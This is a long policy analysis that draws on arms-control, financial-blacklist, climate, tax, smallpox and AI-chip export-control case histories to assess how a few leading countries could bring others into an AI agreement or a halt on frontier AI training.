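Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors enforce the FATF's standards. When the FATF lists a country, they become less willing to lend there, and the country's own banks then lobby their government for reform. In her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she argues that this process leads to deep and significant improvements in compliance. She finds that listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in what a country's banks owed to banks abroad, which is larger than the median fall during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

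Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) set out to replicate these results in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*. In their finished study, they note that missing data had reduced Morse's main sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they dropped the control variables, which made little difference in the small sample, they could use all 47, plus 88 countries that had never been listed. The estimated fall shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no consistent sign of harm to portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

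They suggest that banks have better information than the lists provide. Banks have to consult dozens or even hundreds of other lists, and many pay specialist companies for up-to-date reports on individual clients. In field experiments by other researchers, banks offered services to fictitious customers whose descriptions should have made them suspicious. Banks in the leading financial powers were among the worst offenders.

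A La Trobe University study, *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), found more mixed results. Listing often coincided with worse economic figures between 2008 and 2015, but some indicators improved in later years. This change may be because, from 2016, the FATF added only countries that had committed to reform. According to the study, none of these correlations proves that listing caused the result.

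Governments still behave as if the lists were dangerous. They hire consultants to prepare for reviews, and they pass laws to stay off the lists. One official compared the threat of being listed to "a gun to the head". Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that governments comply partly because they fear a punishment that mostly doesn't arrive. If so, the leading countries have gained a lot of influence from a fairly weak threat, but that influence might not last if governments stopped believing the threat.

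Fear has also changed laws more than behaviour. Case-Ruchala and Nance describe much of the compliance as ceremonial, because states adopted the standards but then failed to make banks apply them. If an AI agreement spread this way, most countries could soon have a law on testing models but few inspectors able to tell whether a company had tested its models.

### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox was a weakest-link problem. As long as the virus was spreading in one country, travellers could carry it to any other. In 1972, a pilgrim brought it back from Iraq to Yugoslavia, which had not had a case in four decades. The outbreak infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated about 18 million people to stop it.

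The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958 at the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states. The Assembly adopted the goal in 1959, but countries contributed little money for several years. A better-funded campaign began in 1967, when smallpox was still established in 31 countries and infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. Governments ran the campaign through the World Health Organization without needing a treaty.

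Two countries provided much of the help. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine, and the United States paid for a campaign in 20 countries in West and Central Africa. But the two could not have eradicated smallpox through an agreement between themselves, because the disease had long since disappeared from both and nearly all the work had to be done in other countries.

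Poorer countries had good reason to take part, because their own people were dying of smallpox, but some had more urgent problems. Ethiopia was more concerned about malaria and did not begin its national campaign until 1971. Some governments also concealed outbreaks. Health workers eventually found that they could search for cases and vaccinate the people around each one instead of vaccinating everybody, which made eradication possible even where the health service was weak.

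The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign had cost about $300 million since 1967, and the countries where the disease was spreading paid around two thirds of that. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, mostly on vaccination, and no longer needed to.

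In Weber's laboratory games, groups that started with all 12 players always ended up at the lowest level of effort. The students could not help a player who was holding the group back, but rich countries could send vaccine, money and doctors where they were needed. Their reason to help grew as the campaign went on, because once only one infected country was left, helping it would let every other country stop vaccinating.

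The smallpox virus was also an unusually easy target. It infects only people, it causes a rash that is hard to miss, and the vaccine protects for years. Just as importantly, no government gained anything by letting its citizens catch the disease.

Governments could still want the virus as a weapon. The Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox for this purpose while it was helping to eradicate the disease, as former officials of its weapons programme later revealed. The campaign could still succeed because it only had to stop people from infecting one another. A halt to AI training would fail under that kind of deception, because the secret programme would be what the halt was meant to prevent.

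### What it took to bring in the rest

The FATF best fits the pattern of a few leaders and many followers. The followers gained little from adopting its rules except being off its lists, and many did only what seemed necessary for that. The NPT also fits the pattern for the many countries that had never seriously wanted the bomb. But the countries most able or eager to build one had to be protected, paid or threatened, and some built one anyway.

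The industrial countries could start the Montreal Protocol without the rest of the world, but they could not finish phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals without China and India, which wanted money before they would join. Smallpox eradication did not follow this pattern. The leading countries supplied vaccine and organisation, but an agreement that covered only their own territory would have achieved nothing.

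A rule that every country must enforce, such as a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, partly resembles smallpox eradication, and poorer governments would probably need help to enforce it. A halt to frontier training looks more like the NPT for the followers, because most countries would be giving up something they were not about to do.

In these four cases, no two leading rivals gave up what they were competing over. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear arsenals, and the G7 wrote financial rules that its members found acceptable. The Montreal Protocol required the leading producers to give up a product, but their companies could sell substitutes. These cases are therefore much better evidence that other countries would follow the United States and China than that those two would agree to a halt.

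## Case histories: agreements that failed or stalled

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, weapons the two countries had been competing to build. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other do it. So two rivals can make a deep agreement, but this one lasted only until 2019.

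The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty first ran into trouble over compliance. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied this and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and it had no neutral body to settle such a dispute. The argument continued for five years before the United States withdrew, with the support of its NATO allies.

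China's absence gave the United States another reason to leave. In 2017 Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member. The United States could not match those missiles on land while it remained in the treaty. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to withdraw, he complained about China as well as Russia.

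The United States and Russia had anticipated this problem. In 2007 they jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but none did. Joining would have required China to destroy most of its missiles, while the United States and Russia kept their long-range ones.

It is hard to know whether the United States would have left the treaty because of China alone. The United States had stayed in for years while China's missile force grew, which suggests that Russia's conduct mattered more. But a third country's growing arsenal made the treaty less worth saving.

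No agreement has replaced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States tested a missile of a previously banned range 16 days after the treaty ended. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but it abandoned that promise in August 2025.

### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In 2023 Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in protest at American support for Ukraine, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

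Daryl Kimball, who leads the Arms Control Association, mostly blames Trump in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump did not try to negotiate a successor, and he turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the main limits while the two countries worked one out. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China.

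Russia's account is harsher. Its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told a Russian state outlet that the United States wanted to keep its nuclear capability available, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). Putin's offer was less generous than it sounds, because it would not have restored the inspections Russia had suspended.

China has consistently refused three-way talks on nuclear arms reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. In 2025 it had roughly 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had stockpiles of around 4,000. If all three accepted New START's limit, China could more than double its arsenal. If they froze their stockpiles at current levels, China would have to accept one about 15% the size of each of the others. Neither formula would easily satisfy both Washington and Beijing.

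At first the United States and Russia, the former partners in New START, seemed willing to wait. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal in February to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries discussed a new agreement. But when the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good"), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), described a complete lack of dialogue. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

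Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping finally discussed nuclear weapons together in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. In this case, the smaller group produced the less demanding text. Kimball points out that the same three countries, together with France and Britain, had made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022.

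The American government was no longer satisfied with a two-country agreement because a third country was catching up and had little reason to join. Negotiators failed for that reason, not because they had too many parties to manage. The same thing could happen to a halt on AI training between the United States and China if another country approached their level while the halt was in force.

### The nuclear test ban

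The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which requires consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. *30 years later* (2026), published by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), recounts how Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly. It needed only a majority there and passed by 158 votes to 3.

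Changing the forum overcame India's veto within about a month, but India gained another veto because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it. According to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, these are the countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Critics warned at the time that requiring all 44 ratifications endangered the whole treaty.

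They were right. By August 2026 the treaty had 179 parties, but nine of the 44 were still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026):

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

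In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority. Russia later cited the US failure to ratify as its reason for withdrawing its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

#### A ban that countries mostly observe

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not legally in force, but nuclear testing has fallen sharply since its adoption in 1996. Countries conducted more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, and fewer than 12 in the three decades since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have all declared voluntary moratoria.

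The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't the only reason nuclear testing has nearly stopped. Several nuclear powers had already stopped before the treaty opened for signature, and computer simulations and other experiments let them maintain their weapons without nuclear explosions. They also watch one another. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first (Newsday, 2026). This restraint works much like a self-enforcing agreement among a few countries, even though the treaty includes many more.

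The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a monitoring network of more than 300 stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly conducted a small test at Lop Nor in June 2020, a case described in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). The network had recorded two tiny seismic events there 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to identify their cause. China denied the accusation, and the treaty organisation has no way to investigate further.

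The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has no legal force because all 44 countries on a specified list must ratify it first. An easier rule would probably have brought it into force long ago, but inspectors still couldn't have visited China's Lop Nor test site unless China had also ratified. The treaty still doesn't bind the few countries whose tests matter most because of those countries' own interests.

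A strict minimum participation clause worked much better in the experiment by McEvoy and his colleagues than it has in the nuclear test ban treaty, because a player who refused to join got nothing from the others. A government that refuses to ratify the test ban loses little, since other countries have mostly stopped testing anyway.

The treaty's wide membership makes it more embarrassing to oppose. In 2025, the United States was the only country to vote against a UN resolution supporting it. But Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected governments to criticise selectively at the 2026 review conference. The non-aligned countries were reluctant to blame Russia or China, and European governments would hesitate to support language aimed at the United States. Among nearly 180 parties, some will usually prefer not to criticise a powerful country that acts against the others' wishes.

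### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had a more flexible rule for taking effect than the test ban, and no single country could block it. It required ratification by at least 55 parties, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 named nuclear powers and 40 others | About 20 months |
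| Montreal Protocol | 11 parties with two thirds of consumption | Under 16 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's emissions | About 7 years |
| Test ban | 44 named countries | Not in force after 30 years |

The United States produced about 36% of the emissions that counted towards the Kyoto Protocol's 55% threshold. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The remaining industrial countries produced about 64%, so they could reach the threshold only if Russia, with 17%, ratified. Russia ratified in 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

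Other countries brought the Kyoto Protocol into force without the United States, then the largest emitter, but most members had no binding targets. Fewer than 40 did, and they had to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. China ratified without a target and became the world's largest emitter before that period began. In 1997, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set no commitments for developing countries. As with New START, American politicians objected to limits that left out a rising competitor.

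Countries faced no penalty for staying out of the Kyoto Protocol. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, whereas Kyoto left the United States free to sell to its members as before. Kyoto members that missed their targets were supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but a country could avoid this by leaving. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Barrett's argument about participation predicts this, because a rule against cheating has little effect if members can legally leave.

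The 36 countries that took part throughout the Kyoto Protocol's first period all met their targets, although nine needed credits for cuts made elsewhere. They succeeded partly because industry in Eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990, before the treaty existed. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and the amendment that created this period did not take effect until the period's last day.

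The Kyoto Protocol took effect despite its many members, but its large membership put little pressure on the United States. The protocol didn't achieve more because the largest emitters either refused limits or were never subject to them, and the members had not created a way to penalize refusal.

### The shipping emissions plan

Shipping produces around 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a plan called the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would have set limits on the emissions from ships' fuel and charged ships that exceeded them. The money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries.

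Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the IMO plan could have affected countries that rejected it. IMO members apply the organization's pollution rules to foreign ships in their ports, so American ships would have had to comply on most international voyages even if the United States refused the rules. The American government therefore had good reason to stop the plan rather than just stay out of it.

Formal adoption of the plan required two thirds of the votes cast by members of the relevant convention. Before the meeting in October 2025, the United States threatened its supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then moved to postpone the decision for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49. Some governments had their own doubts about the cost, so the threats may not explain every vote.

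For a while the plan seemed likely to survive. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reported that it emerged largely intact from talks in early September 2026. But another working group ended in November without an agreed text, and several delegations now argued that the IMO's pollution convention did not cover mandatory payments. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported on 30 November that the IMO had given the day reserved for the adoption vote to its regular committee.

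On 4 December, members approved an outline for a replacement that Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker. The outline replaces two sets of targets with a single set that splits later, but does not specify when it would split or how strict the targets would be. It also lets shipping companies meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than originally planned, and negotiations on the full text will resume in April 2027.

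Most countries, including the European Union, China and Brazil, supported the core of the original plan, but a handful thwarted it, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. He said members wanted a compromise, and that a divided decision could complicate later work on guidelines and verification.

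The IMO's voting rule allowed members to overrule a minority, but they chose not to. Dominguez may be right that a rule needs cooperation after its adoption, but Tonga's delegation warned that the compromise only delayed the major fights until the next session.

A small group of countries led by the United States and Saudi Arabia stood in the way of the IMO rules, and the organization's large membership both hurt and helped their chances. So many ports would have enforced the rules that the United States could not comfortably ignore them, but many IMO members are small countries that could not easily withstand American threats.

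### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax works in a similar way but has fared better. In 2021, more than 130 countries and jurisdictions agreed, through the OECD, that multinational companies with annual revenues above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they earn them. If a company pays less than 15% in some country, that country can collect the difference first. If that country doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can.

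This last step is a fallback against free riding. If a government refuses to tax its own companies, another government can collect the tax, so the companies save no money. Once enough countries apply the rule, a country has less to gain by staying out.

The United States had supported the deal under President Joe Biden, but Congress never adopted it, and Trump rejected it in January 2025. Other countries could still use the fallback to tax American companies, so Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from those countries. In June 2025, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

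The wider group accepted what the G7 had settled. According to the Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026), the group adopted a package on 5 January 2026 that followed the G7's request to let the minimum tax coexist with the American system. The accounting network RSM reports that 147 members agreed. Companies based in a country with an approved tax system can now escape both the charge by their home country and the fallback, though only the United States qualified when the package was adopted.

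The exemption is large but not complete. American companies are still subject to the US minimum tax on foreign profits, as MSCI's *OECD Reaches Agreement On Global Minimum Tax Arrangement* (2026) notes. Other countries can still collect the 15% on profits American companies earn within their borders. Ireland, where many of these companies have subsidiaries, expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

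More than 130 governments managed to agree in 2021 and 147 in 2026, so the number of governments was not the main problem here either. The European Union did have trouble because its tax laws need unanimity, which let first Poland and then Hungary delay the necessary law in 2022. But the United States could get its companies a global exemption, which neither Poland nor Hungary could do, because it had enough economic power to threaten the other governments.

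The pressure from so many countries backing the tax was enough to make the American government negotiate, but not enough to make it accept the same rules as everyone else. According to RegFollower, critics say the exemption costs other countries billions in revenue and shifts momentum for tax reform from the OECD to the United Nations.

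## How export controls and market rules spread

When the United States rejected the global minimum tax, other governments changed the tax to meet American objections. American export controls on AI chips put similar pressure on other governments, this time to follow an American rule. Since October 2022, the United States has used these controls to try to keep the most advanced chips out of China, and it has applied them to companies in countries that never agreed to them. If a few countries can bind the rest on AI without their consent, these controls should provide evidence of it.

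### From CoCom to Wassenaar

In 1949, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep arms, nuclear materials and civilian technology with military uses out of the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members, eventually 17, decided by consensus, so one government could block an exception that another wanted for its own exporters.

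Even these allies enforced the rules unevenly. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and the other members did not find out for years.

CoCom disbanded in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participating states, including Russia and several other countries that CoCom was meant to keep technology from. They agree on lists of sensitive goods by consensus, but each government decides what to license, and none can veto another's sales. Wassenaar has more members than CoCom had but constrains them less, though the end of the Cold War probably explains more of the weakening than the larger membership does.

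By 2022 the Wassenaar Arrangement was of little use for controlling AI chips. Russia could block additions to its control lists, and Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, was not a member. The United States therefore imposed chip controls on its own.

### Who can say no

On 7 October 2022 the American government stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. It also restricted the equipment China would need to make such chips itself. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, calls the policy a landmark in relations between the two countries.

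The United States also claimed authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which practically all chipmakers use. A Taiwanese factory therefore needs an American license to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer, even if Taiwanese law allows the sale. This claim is effective because very few companies can perform some of the steps in making a chip.

| Step | Where the leading companies are | Alternatives |
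|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | United States | Chinese designs, so far weaker |
| Software for designing chips | Mostly United States | Few for the most advanced chips |
| Machines that print the finest patterns, using extreme ultraviolet light | Netherlands (ASML), with mirrors from Germany | None |
| Machines that etch, coat and inspect chips | United States and Japan | Each country's companies can replace some of the other's |
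| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | South Korea and the United States, on a much smaller scale |
| Fast memory for AI chips | South Korea and United States | Chinese memory, some generations behind |

Oye observed that a single supplier can defeat an embargo, but in chipmaking a single supplier's government can also enforce one alone. Nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, so the Dutch government could stop China from making them that way even if every other country were willing to help. If companies in two countries can perform a step, both governments have to refuse to let them supply China.

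Foreign companies could supply much of the equipment that the United States wanted to restrict. The United States makes no advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and Japanese companies compete with American ones in several other kinds of tools. A 2024 report on the website The Republic of Agora found that toolmakers in third countries had taken advantage of controls imposed only by the United States to win new business in China. It recommended that Washington limit further unilateral controls on this equipment and give allies better reasons to adopt their own.

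### Eleven months to bring in two allies

The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure, but the company could still sell somewhat older ones there that were good enough for many advanced chips. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and the Dutch controls followed on 1 September, nearly 11 months after the American rules.

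That is quick compared with the 28-month average for trade agreements in Moser and Rose's study, but it still gave Chinese factories time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML was partly filling old orders, many for machines the new rules didn't cover, so the delay doesn't explain the whole increase.

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, the American rules dragged both allies into the conflict against their will, and both kept resisting parts of the rules. The United States also offered an incentive to cooperate. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes an update in December 2024 that exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted controls in line with American policy. The same update put 140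 companies and other organisations on a trade blacklist, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

So even this small coalition of existing military partners took pressure and something in return to form. It was also aimed at a country outside the coalition. The Dutch and Japanese had to give up sales, but they were not asked to stop developing AI themselves.

### Sorting the world into tiers

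The controls soon had to be tightened because Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could legally sell to China. The American government judged that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in The Republic of Agora, 2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that the people who wrote the rules had underestimated how far a company could get by using many weaker chips instead of fewer good ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, set stricter limits in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

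In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the system to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also put controls on the *weights* of certain advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run a copy. For chips, it sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely.
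- Some 120 countries faced national limits, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for approved companies.
- China, Russia and about twenty others under American arms embargoes could buy none.

With this rule, one government tried to set AI policy for nearly 200 countries by deciding how much hardware each could have. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, so the rule split the EU's single market in two. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions protests from America's partners and from industry. In May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

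The framework therefore never ran long enough to show whether other countries would have obeyed it. Its withdrawal shows only that the leader had something to lose when the followers complained. American companies wanted to sell chips to the countries in the middle group, and those countries might have looked for another supplier.

### Selling to the rival after all

Policy towards China itself then went back and forth. In April 2025 the United States banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed the ban that summer, and in December Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made this official in January 2026. Officials had previously refused licenses for such chips by default, but now they would consider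 each application on its merits.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that these sales would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, and that the change would make enforcement harder. The change could also have made enforcement harder abroad. A Dutch or Japanese minister who has told a company to give up Chinese customers for security reasons will find that harder to defend when Nvidia is allowed to apply to sell to them.

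Washington kept other parts of the system. In June 2026 it confirmed that companies headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, needed a license for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company could not avoid the controls by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, though it could still rent time on chips that someone else owned there.

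### The rules of November 2026

The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule has two main parts.

Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of what chips can do. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. For comparison, xAI was training models on about 100,000 in 2024. Morrison Foerster note that the limit applies to the combined total of linked data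 centres, and also covers chips whose owner starts serving Chinese customers after buying them. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the American government considers especially likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further licensing rules, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

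#### How the transit countries responded

Malaysia has become one of the main places where Chinese companies rent computing. It had required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, and its government moved further within days of the new American measures:

- On 12 November, before the rule appeared, the trade minister said Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).
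- On 18 November he said data centres should comply with the American rules, and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once it knew the requirements.
- On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related entities. Malaysia's trade ministry then had data centre operators told not to host or serve any of them.

Singapore's government responded similarly, saying in a statement that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

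Malaysia had a lot of investment at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Across all industries, American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit and Chinese investors for about 38 billion. Malaysia would prefer to keep both countries' investment, but a data centre without American chips would attract few customers from either.

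Lenders reacted before the rule came out. Banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped by 13 November (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Morse argued that banks enforce the FATF's financial blacklists in this way. The evidence for market pressure looks stronger here, though it rests on what a few executives said.

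Malaysia may not enforce the rules any better than many governments enforced the FATF's. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), the minister was still asking Washington what the rules meant, and he said he had received no evidence that tenants of Malaysian data centres had illegally re-exported chips.

### How much gets through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, gives the most careful public estimate for 2024, between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median estimate of 140,000.

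The ends of that range support opposite conclusions about the policy. Analysts think Nvidia legally sold China about a million H20s in 2024. An H100 has almost seven times the processing performance of an H20 by the American measure. If all the smuggled chips were as good as an H100, 10,000 of them would have added only about 7% to the processing power of those legal sales, but 140,000 would have nearly doubled it.

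Later reports fit the middle of the range better than the bottom. The Financial Times found in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $35,000 to $50,000 each, that would be 20,000 to 29,000 chips, or around 100,000 a year. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies breaking the rules, and the $12 billion is the value of everything it bought, not an estimate of smuggling.

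Renting chips abroad may be the larger gap in the controls, and until November much of it was legal. The Institute for Security and Technology called it a path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy the chips. There is no good public total, but an anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that some operators had reserved half of their future electricity for Chinese clients. He also said that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-east Asia might now never be built. He is only one source, but if he is even roughly right, Chinese demand abroad was too large to be a side effect of the controls.

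China also makes its own AI chips, mostly designed by Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis, a research company, gave a higher estimate of around 800,000, partly because Huawei had a stockpile of parts made by TSMC. Both estimates are well below Nvidia's output of several million chips a year, most of which are better than Huawei's.

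In the earlier example of countries A and B, leakage of about 7% was enough to break up their pact. American export controls have lasted despite much more leakage, probably because even a partial shortage in China leaves the United States further ahead. Leakage would do more harm to a mutual halt to training. If a tenth of the world's frontier training continued elsewhere, the countries that had stopped might lose their lead to whoever was doing it.

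### Did the controls work, or did they train a competitor?

People who think the controls worked can point to the companies the controls targeted. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites a company that blamed stalled operations on trouble getting "bottleneck equipment". Chinese factories have no extreme ultraviolet machines from ASML, and Huawei's output would surely be higher if they did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much compute as it wanted. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has campaigned for the controls.

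Opponents of the controls argue that they gave China's chip industry customers it could not have won by itself. In September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a processor that a Chinese factory had made using a 7-nanometre process, about two generations more advanced than the American rules were meant to allow. *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Huawei has since been rebuilding the whole supply chain inside China, and that the policy has cost American, Dutch, Korean and other companies hundreds of billions of dollars. It also argues that the controls have blocked progress on an international system for AI safety, because no such system can work without China.

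China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since at least 2014, well before the 2022 export controls, so the controls can't have caused all of its shift to domestic chips. But they do seem to have changed its priorities. When the US let sales of the H20 chip resume in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. This may have been a bargaining tactic, but if China is turning down better chips to protect its own suppliers, chip controls are losing their influence over it.

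Both sides could be right about different periods. Denying China equipment hurts it most in the first years, before it has substitutes. If so, the controls gave the United States time, and their value depends on how it uses that time.

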